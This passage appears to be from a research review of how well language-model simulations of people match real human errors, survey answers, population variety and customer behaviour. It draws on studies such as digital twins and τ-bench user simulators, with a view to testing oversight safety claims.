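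Programming exercises gave a seemingly more encouraging result. Keramati, Cao and colleagues, in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had five models write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' exercises and compared them with about 74,000 real submissions. Two of the researchers judged 401 programs without knowing which were real. They mistook 164 of the 196 simulated programs (83.7%) for students' work and rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale).

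The finding that judges took 83.7% of the simulated programs for students' work would mean more if Keramati and colleagues had also reported that share for real programs. A share of about 84% would mean the judges couldn't tell the two apart, while 99% would mean they had some ability to do so. The simulated programs' higher plausibility rating is also a warning sign, because a faithful simulation should look exactly as plausible as real students' work. Two tidy kinds of error, faulty conditions and mishandled boundaries, made up 68% of the simulated errors but only 37% of the real ones. Errors that fitted no single category, including programs with several faults at once, made up 7% of the simulated errors and 28% of the real ones.

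Part of this difference came from the instructions, which asked for exactly one logical error per program. The errors therefore have good face validity as examples for training teachers, but would be a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's programs needed about 16 edits on average to match the nearest real student program, while GPT-5's needed 81 to 101, depending on the prompt. The judges saw only Claude Sonnet 4's programs.

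### How errors change with load and wording

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether mental load affects simulated people as it affects real ones. Their 1,648 participants chatted with a program, and then each made one of six choices. Three tested framing effects, where the wording of the options changes what people choose, and three tested status quo bias, where an option becomes more popular if it is the existing arrangement. Some participants had an easy chat, for example about whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performers whose fees and ratings depended on one another, and remember the details of the last one. The harder chat strengthened two of the three framing effects and had little effect on status quo bias.

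Pilli and Nallur then gave models each participant's demographic details and the conversation so far, and had them make the same choice. One prompt told the model to answer as naturally as a human participant would in everyday life. Another told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with the strength of each bias after the easy chat and after the hard one. The unit is Cohen's h, which compares the shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of people who choose an option under two presentations:

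h = 2 arcsin √p<sub>1</sub> − 2 arcsin √p<sub>2</sub>.

If half of people choose an option under one presentation, an h of 0.57 means that 77% choose it under the other. The maximum is 3.14, which means that nobody chooses the option under one presentation and everybody chooses it under the other.

| Choice | People | Model told to answer naturally | Model told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan (framing) | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.25 → 2.30 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
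| Restaurant distance (framing) | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.90 → 0.12 | 1.17 → 0.93 |
| Bus or car (framing) | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.09 → 1.82 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.60 | 2.78 → 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |
| Job offer (status quo) | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 | 2.19 → 2.63 |

When told to answer naturally, the model was biased wherever people were, but usually far too strongly, and it mostly did not reproduce the effect of load. The harder chat made people more biased in the choice between bus and car but made the model slightly less biased. It also weakened the model's bias in the budget problem, where people's bias stayed the same. When told to be biased, the model came close to the human figures for bus or car, but it showed an almost total bias in the investment problem, where people showed practically none.

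Pilli and Nallur conclude that their models reproduced both the biases and the effect of load on them. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. They ran the models at temperature zero, which probably exaggerated the biases. Replacing people's replies in the transcripts with random text hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, so the models made little use of what each person had said. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. When GPT-5 wasn't instructed to be biased, the order of the six problems by its change under load was almost the reverse of the human order, although six problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

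Rewording a familiar item is a way to check whether a model is merely recalling how people responded to it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and altered a word or two in each so that the meaning changed a lot. 374 people and four models rated how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to +4. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. People rated this −2.94 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. When "shame" was changed to "shave", people's average rating rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only to −3.82.

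Across all the scenarios, people's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.54. The models' ratings changed less than people's did, so their correlations were higher, between 0.80 and 0.99. Correlations between human and model ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original, published scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones, so a researcher who tested the models only on the published scenarios would have thought they matched people almost perfectly.

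These were ratings, with no right answers. The models were old even in 2025, and a current one may well notice that the elder is getting a shave. For the two most human-like models, the difference from people's 0.54 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a further test found that they responded to the changes differently from people. Still, Schröder and colleagues show that a close match on published items can't be taken as evidence of a match on new ones.

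Changing one word in a problem can also cause errors in both people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models simple problems about everyday causes. One problem asks whether soup on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. People and models both tend to answer "warmer", though both do well when the soup is on the stove. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on the table gets colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for stew. Some of these errors may come from a reasonable guess about why anyone would mention the stove. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problems again, so the errors aren't random carelessness.

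The model that best matched people, gemma-4-12b, tended to do badly on the same categories of problem as they did, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of category and question format. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the model and identified some components that respond to the particular objects in a problem and others that respond to the abstract relation between them. Switching off the object components quickly destroyed the resemblance to human answers, while switching off the relation components did less damage than switching off components at random. The model's answers apparently resemble people's because it responds to particular objects, such as "stew" and "stove", much as people do.

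The 0.89 figure slightly overstates how closely the simulation matches people, because it comes from the best of 46 models and compares averages over whole categories. On individual problems in the follow-up, the correlation was 0.40. More capable models were less human-like. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, while people got 71%.

The soup and beard results are compatible if models respond largely to familiar combinations of words. Models will then resemble people on tasks where people do the same, and differ from them on tasks where people stop to think about the meaning. A reviewer who approves a command because it looks like the previous forty may also be responding to familiar wording. If so, the right model might simulate that reviewer fairly well, but results on the soup problem can't establish that.

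### Errors on instruction and errors from examples

Much of the mismatch arises because a model instructed to forget still has every digit in its input, while a person who has forgotten the seventh digit has no correct copy to consult. The instruction may produce about the right number of errors, but it doesn't determine where they should fall. The model has to place them using patterns from its training text, and the result is often a stereotype of human error, such as one wrong digit in the middle or one clean bug per program.

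Suppose uploads make up a fifth of dangerous commands and deletions make up the rest. If real reviewers miss half of the dangerous uploads and none of the deletions, they miss 10% overall. A model told that people miss one dangerous command in ten may also miss 10%, but spread its misses over both types. The company would then see no reason to redesign the upload prompt, where all the real errors occur.

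Instructed errors are also too easy to correct. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave feedback to simulated students that had been assigned a misconception. They were about as likely to change an answer after feedback unrelated to the misconception as after feedback that addressed it. In both cases the model dropped the false belief and solved the problem again from its own knowledge. Asking it to reflect on its wrong answer first didn't help. This matters for accident research because Whaley and Kelly trace dependent errors to operators who keep a wrong picture of the plant. A simulated operator who gives up that picture as soon as a colleague comments would make recovery look much too easy.

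Limiting what the model has to work with gives its errors a real cause. The four notes do this, and so does using a model that is bad at mathematics. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes adding a second model that estimates how likely a person of a given background is to know a fact. The first model can then use the fact with that probability. This would help only if the estimates were accurate.

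The four notes helped modestly when Wang and colleagues tried to predict which of two texts people would remember better. They had 100 people read invented biographies and answer questions from memory. The best simulated reader, a small model with the four notes, picked the right text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without such a limit, the most advanced models predicted that readers would remember everything.

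Examples of real human errors help more than instructions, provided they come from the task being simulated. Wang and colleagues put the complete records of five participants into GPT-5.4's prompt. Records from the digit task made the model's digit scores more human-like, and records from a word-recognition task did the same for its word-recognition scores. Records from the other task barely helped, even though both tasks test short-term memory. The comparison covered only scores, so it doesn't show whether the examples also made the model's errors the same kinds that people make.

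A model trained on a large amount of human data still needs examples from the task itself. Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. On the reworded scenarios, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.64 for Llama without that training.

Keramati and colleagues cite a study by MacNeil and colleagues in which GPT-4 produced a realistic mix of programming bugs only after the researchers had described the common bugs and how often each occurs. But a simulation used to test a safety claim about reviewers is supposed to supply those frequencies itself.

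## Population comparisons: are simulated people too alike?

A safety claim usually covers a whole workforce or user base, so a simulation needs the right mix of people as well as the right average. Most evidence about that mix comes from surveys, because thousands of people answer the same questions and researchers can measure how much their answers vary. Most survey questions have no wrong answer, so this evidence is only indirectly about human error. But if simulated people barely differ in how much they trust an algorithm, they probably won't differ enough in how carefully they check its output.

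### Measuring homogeneity

The simplest form of homogeneity is too little spread in the simulated answers. To measure it, researchers divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a ratio of 0.7 means the simulated answers have about half the variance of the human answers (0.7² = 0.49).

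Simulated groups can also differ too much from one another while their members are too alike. If 24% of one political group and 13% of another have great confidence in banks, the real gap is 11 percentage points, and a simulated gap of 33 points exaggerates it threefold. A related measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

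The share of variance explained by group membership is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the groups differ and everybody within a group gives the same answer. The total spread can hide a lack of variety within groups. If every simulated liberal answers 2 on a seven-point scale and every simulated conservative answers 6, the total spread may well match the human figure although neither group contains any variety.

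Simulated people that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. To test for this, a researcher can take the questions that two of them both got wrong, count how often they gave the same wrong answer, and compare that rate with the rate for pairs of real people. The comparison is needed because nearly everyone finds some wrong answers plausible. This measure doesn't work when reviewers can only approve or deny, because two reviewers who are both wrong about a case have always made the same choice. In that situation, the researcher needs to estimate how likely a second reviewer is to miss a hazard that the first one missed.

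### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated person modelled on a particular real one. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with their originals in 19 preregistered studies. They published their plans and the 164 outcomes they would measure before collecting the data.

The twins came from an existing dataset of more than 2,000 Americans, who each answered over 500 questions in four sessions totalling nearly two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, shopping choices and well-known experiments on bias. To create a twin, a program gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a prompt containing one person's complete record, about 128,000 characters, and then a new questionnaire. Of the original participants, 1,784 answered new questionnaires themselves, on subjects such as hiring algorithms,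 online privacy and sharing misinformation.

Peng and colleagues also tested personas with less information. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's answer, measured as a fraction of the scale. Correlation measures how well the simulation distinguishes people who score high on an outcome from those who score low.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
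|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but random answers were already 63% accurate. Only about an eighth of that improvement came from information about the person. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140.

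The twins' averages were off by 0.35 human standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' average about as accurate as an average from ten real people. Running more twins wouldn't help much, because most of the error is bias rather than sampling noise.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no information about anyone. The twins also stereotyped, since their answers were even closer (0.132) to those of personas given only demographics. The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically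 moderate.

The remaining two distortions could directly affect a simulation of oversight. The twins' ideological biases included a favourable view of technology. They accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their originals and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Simulated reviewers with this bias might trust an AI agent too much. The last distortion, hyper-rationality, could instead lead them to make too few errors. The twins knew more than their originals and chose more of the answers that reflect good reasoning. For example, they were much better informed about the fees and surcharges that companies charge. A simulated workforce could therefore be both too trusting and too competent, and its overall error rate might look right because the two faults cancel.

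The twins showed human biases in some famous experiments, but not always in the same ones as people did. When choosing between energy plans, people tended to stay with a green plan if it was the default, but the twins didn't. The twins showed a strong default effect on a classic question about organ donation, where people showed none. Reminders about accuracy made the twins more selective about which headlines they would share, as published research had predicted, but had no such effect on people. The twins apparently followed the literature when they recognised the experiment.

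The correlation is low partly because the task is hard. Peng and colleagues gave the same records to a conventional statistical model and also let it learn from up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Its average correlation still stayed below 0.29. Much of what distinguishes one person's answer from another's is therefore not in the records, or at least not in a form that either method can use.

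### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out much of the variation around them. Their clearest example is a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22.

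Human choices in the experiment cluster at 33, 50 and 66, with many others scattered between. GPT-4 reproduced the three peaks but chose the numbers between them much less often. A researcher could therefore have used the simulation to identify the common strategies, but would have greatly underestimated the share of players doing something unusual. That error matters for safety claims because accidents often begin with unusual behaviour.

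Wu and colleagues report similar findings from studies of multi-agent simulations. In simulated markets, the models reproduced overall patterns but varied significantly less in their behaviour than human traders did. In a simulated evacuation, groups with different personas behaved differently, but individuals took similar routes.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some human data. All fourteen checked the average, and nine also checked the spread. Seven of those nine found less variety than among people, and one of the other two didn't compare its spread directly with human data. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread. Wu and colleagues selected papers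 from leading venues and highly cited work, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

Simulated text can also be too uniform. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people and GPT-4o edit article summaries for a given audience. When the audience was children, the simulated editors' versions averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the people's averaged 88. The simulated versions also had a less varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 66% of the text, compared with 75% for people. Part of that difference is due to length, since longer texts repeat more words.

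The study also shows how easily a human benchmark can lose its careless participants. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. These exclusions are sensible in a study of writing style, but in a study of oversight, people who rush or change nothing are the most important to simulate.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

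*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found mostly the opposite of a common worry among researchers, that language models erase the differences between social groups. The study gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama) the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models answered 26 questions in all.

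When the models gave single answers, the median gap between simulated groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times the gap between real groups on the US survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international one. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulation. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels on whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, while simulated answers differed by 74 points.

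When Chen and colleagues had Sonnet's simulated respondents identify which group holds an attitude most strongly, the respondents picked the wrong group in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A company that used such a simulation to decide which employees need more training in checking AI output could easily train the wrong department.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, and the best model only tied with it. On the international survey, the table got about 39% right and the models got between 17% and 28%. Larger models did not stereotype less, and Sonnet generally stereotyped more than the smaller Haiku.

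Some of this exaggeration may come from Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt, which told the model to predict how a specific person would respond. Suppose 52% of liberals and 48% of conservatives would answer yes. The best guess is yes for every liberal and no for every conservative, so a real gap of 4 points becomes 100 points, and η² rises from 0.0016 to 1, even if the model's estimates of the percentages are correct. The researchers also asked for a probability for each possible answer, which brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but the stereotyping remained.

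Simulated people are also too consistent from one topic to another. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models' answers to 52 questions about attitudes with Americans' answers. The simulated attitudes were much more closely linked, so each one was a better predictor of the rest. A simulation of reviewers with the same flaw would make anyone who is careful about deletions always careful about uploads too. This would exaggerate how often the same person misses several different warnings.

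Accurate overall percentages can hide these problems. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) say that earlier simulations by their polling firm, Verasight, came within four percentage points of the population figures on common political questions but had many larger errors for subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an academic study of 18 models, also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

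### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with people

A repeatable simulation isn't necessarily accurate, since one in which everybody always gives the same answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research group blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that measured repeatability and accuracy separately. They ran a 123-variable survey about plant-based meat with real people in three weekly waves, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

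When a model was asked for a batch of respondents in one prompt, the results passed the researchers' consistency checks 59% of the time. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. A two-stage method, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86%, almost the same as the 87% for the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every simulated condition, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. A company that checked only whether its simulation's results repeated from week to week would have thought the two-stage method as good as a human survey.

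### Why simulated people are alike

Wu and colleagues attribute the average persona to likelihood training, in which a model learns to give high probability to the words that actually follow in a vast collection of text. They argue that this rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. The mathematics of the training suggests that this can't be the whole story. If a fraction p of texts continue in a certain way and the model gives that continuation probability q, the average penalty is

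L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. For p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.325 if the model gives the right probability and 0.470 if it gives 0.01. So training punishes a model for suppressing a continuation that one text in ten contains.

A more likely problem is that text is a poor sample of behaviour. People who write about the number-guessing game explain why someone would choose 33 or 22, and few have reason to write about choosing 41. A model could match its training text exactly and still underestimate how often people choose 41.

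Another possible cause is preference tuning, the later training in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer. Peng and colleagues suggest it as one possible source of their twins' ideological biases. A direct test would give one model the same survey before and after this training. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran that comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the original training text.

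There is better evidence that a shared model makes different personas more alike. Peng and colleagues gave each twin 500 answers to distinguish it from the others, but the twins still resembled the model's default more than they resembled the people they simulated. Shared blind spots are harder to detect in surveys, but they appeared in LeGris and colleagues' puzzle experiments, where the relative difficulty of the puzzles was more similar across models than between models and people.

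Some homogeneity would remain even with a perfect model, if its task is to guess each person's answer. Let Y be a person's answer and g the best guess that the available information allows. The variance of the answers then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(g) + E[(Y − g)²].

The second part is whatever the information can't predict. If the guesses correlate with the answers at r, then Var(g) = r² Var(Y), so the guesses have r times the human standard deviation. Peng and colleagues' statistical model stayed below r = 0.29. Even at that limit, a population of best guesses would have less than a third of the human standard deviation.

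To restore the missing spread, a simulation has to draw each answer at random from the answers a person with this record might give. The correlation with the real person's answers then drops from r to r², or from 0.29 to 0.08. The simulation that best predicts individuals therefore isn't the one that best represents a population, and a study that scores only individual accuracy will favour simulated people who are too alike.

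### Variety or noise?

A fix for homogeneity can make simulated people's responses as varied as real people's without making them more realistic. One check is to run each simulated person twice. Real people differ from one another but are mostly consistent individually, so if a simulated person's two runs differ as much as two different people do, the fix has only added noise. A second check is whether the simulation has become better at distinguishing between real people.

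Raising the sampling temperature fails the second check. Suppose the simulated answers have 0.7 times the human standard deviation and correlate with the real answers at 0.20. Adding enough random variation to match the human spread lowers the correlation to 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. Peng and colleagues saw the same effect in reverse when lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 raised their twins' correlation from 0.197 to 0.232. Noise can still be useful for estimating how many people will make a mistake on a single occasion. But because the program draws new noise for each decision, it makes every simulated person err occasionally instead of making some habitually careless.

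Ordinary temperatures may also add very little variation. Chen and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 1, only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers to the US survey changed between runs. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8%. By comparison, human participants in the interview study described below changed about a fifth of their answers to questions from the same survey within two weeks.

Adding detail to the personas has had mixed results. Columbia University's DAPLab reports that richer descriptions can push simulated answers in a progressive direction. This would shift the whole population without making its members differ more from one another.

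Detail that comes from the people themselves works better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since updated with newer models. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Each person also completed surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Park and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the answers it had to predict and any questions that overlapped with them. The table compares these simulations with ones that used only demographics.

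| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (own answers two weeks later) |
| Standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension of attitudes | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Correlation of attitudes with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

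The spread and the accuracy rose together, which noise alone could not have caused. The simulations also became less like the model's default, which is its simulation of no one in particular. With demographics only, they agreed with the default 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the default fell to 64% and agreement with the real person rose to 73%.

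By contrast, short personas that participants had written about themselves weakened the excessive links between attitudes, but they predicted only 59.7% of answers correctly, slightly fewer than demographics alone. Park and colleagues conclude that the weaker links were due to noise.

Rich records helped a lot in Park and colleagues' study but little in the twin studies. The models differed, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' simulations mostly predicted social attitudes from an interview about social issues and from other questions in the same survey. The twins predicted responses to new experiments that often had little to do with their records.

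Park and colleagues' economic games support this explanation. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people would play, and the simulated players stayed as hyper-rational as before. A life story may likewise be of little use in predicting whether somebody will notice a dangerous upload. Records of the person's past reviews would probably be more useful.

Mixing several models in one population would widen the spread, but the added variety might not resemble the variety among people. Wu and colleagues note that, in repeated games, one study found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 far more forgiving than people, while another found that models never cooperated again after one betrayal. Differences between the games may explain the contradiction. If the models do differ that much, a mixed population would contain both forgiving and unforgiving players, but the researcher's choice of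 models would determine the proportions. Mixing also wouldn't remove blind spots that the models share. Swapping one model for another hasn't solved the problem either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1.

Changing how the model answers takes fewer resources. Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* describes a study in which researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive let models comment on products in their own words, then converted each comment into probabilities for the points on a rating scale. Across 57 surveys of personal care products, this method produced a realistic distribution of ratings and reached 90% of the reliability people show when they answer the same survey twice. But the conversion spreads each comment over several ratings, so a realistic distribution doesn't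 establish that the simulated customers differ from one another as real ones do.

The largest improvement came from fine-tuning. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews, surveys and target answers of some participants and tested it on others. It predicted 75.2% of survey answers correctly and came closer to the human spread than Opus 5.5 did. A version trained on demographics and target answers, without the interviews and surveys, predicted only 62.2% correctly. But in the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, which made its average error smaller than that of any prompted simulation.

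## Real and simulated users of the same AI system

Many safety claims depend on how a person and an AI system respond to each other over several messages, which surveys can't measure. A more direct test is to run the same AI agent on the same tasks, once with simulated users and once with people. Any difference in the agent's results beyond chance must then come from the users. The main tests of this kind use τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a set of customer-service tasks.

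### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has four steps.

1. A language model playing the customer receives an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.
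2. The agent receives the shop's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing its database.
3. The two exchange messages. The agent has to find out who the customer is and what she wants, and get her confirmation before changing an order. She can't see its tool calls.
4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct outcome. It also checks that the agent's messages contained the required facts, in this case the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

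The score depends on both the user and the agent, although people usually quote it as the agent's. If Mei asks for the wrong item and the agent complies, the agent scores 0. Yao and colleagues also reworded their instructions until each task had only one possible outcome, which removed much of the vagueness found in real customers' requests. They acknowledge that an agent can score 1 even if it makes a return without asking for confirmation.

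Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, which is again the average of p<sup>k</sup>, with p now the chance of success. With GPT-4o as the agent, about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks succeeded, and the chance of eight successes in a row was about 25%. If all tasks were equally hard, it would be about 2%. But one model played the customer in all eight attempts, so the 25% is the rate for eight reruns of one simulated customer, not for eight different people.

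### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid Americans play the customers in all 165 tasks. Each of three separate groups covered every task once, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, at rates of up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's.

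Real and simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. In one airline task, the agent asked a person to confirm changes to the wrong booking, and the person replied "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was for Seattle to Dallas and not New York to Chicago, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking. Across all conversations, simulated customers used less accusatory language than real ones and often changed their approach politely instead of objecting.

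To summarise the differences, the researchers defined a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four compare simulated and human behaviour: style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these averages several simple measures, such as the percentage of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

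100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's 49% and people's 15.3% give a politeness score of 48. The fifth score compares ratings of the agent by people and by models. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration gap, which measures whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. If difficulty group i contains a share w<sub>i</sub> of the tasks, and the agent's success rates in it are s<sub>i</sub> with simulated users and h<sub>i</sub> with people, then

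calibration gap = Σ w<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

| Who played the customer | User-Sim Index | Reaction to errors | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 93.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 11.9 |
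| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 88.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 45.3 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 48.9 | 8.1 |

The overall index is a poor basis for choosing a simulator to estimate the agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded little like the human customers, but the agent's success rate with it was as close to the rate with people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. GPT-5.1 resembled people more but had twice the calibration gap. The score for reactions to errors is also crude, because it counts emotional or accusatory words anywhere in a conversation, even where the agent has made no error.

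The human benchmark has its own weaknesses. Participants were playing a role from a card and had no real order to lose. The researchers had GPT-5 screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions and invented no details. This is sensible quality control, but it removes careless customers. If they had been included, the agent's success rate with people might well have been lower than 63.6%, and the simulators would have overstated it by even more.

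In 70.6% of the conversations that the database check marked as failures, the participant said that the agent had succeeded. Some of these agents may have found a valid solution that the check didn't recognise, since later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks. In other conversations, the participant may not have noticed that the agent had done the wrong thing. That human error matters a lot for safety, but the study doesn't separate it from faults in the check.

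### Whose results the simulation predicts

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, in three age bands. They also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 members, and each person did four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated customers, who succeeded in 50% of their attempts at these tasks.

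| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All US participants | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, although only 22 of them spoke AAVE. The differences between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't establish that dialect itself caused the agent's failures.

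The calibration gaps are harder to interpret because of how the researchers measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and picked three tasks at each of the six levels from 0% to 100%. They then compared people's results with those same simulated results. This means the simulation can't overestimate the agent in the 0% group or underestimate it in the 100% group.

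Even a perfect simulator would fail this test. Suppose simulated and real customers behave identically, and the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks that succeed in c of five simulated attempts then have an average true success rate of (c + 1)/7. Some tasks in the 0% group failed all five simulated attempts by chance, so real customers would succeed at 14% of attempts in that group. In the 100% group, they would succeed at 86%. The calibration gap averages 8.6 percentage points across the six groups.

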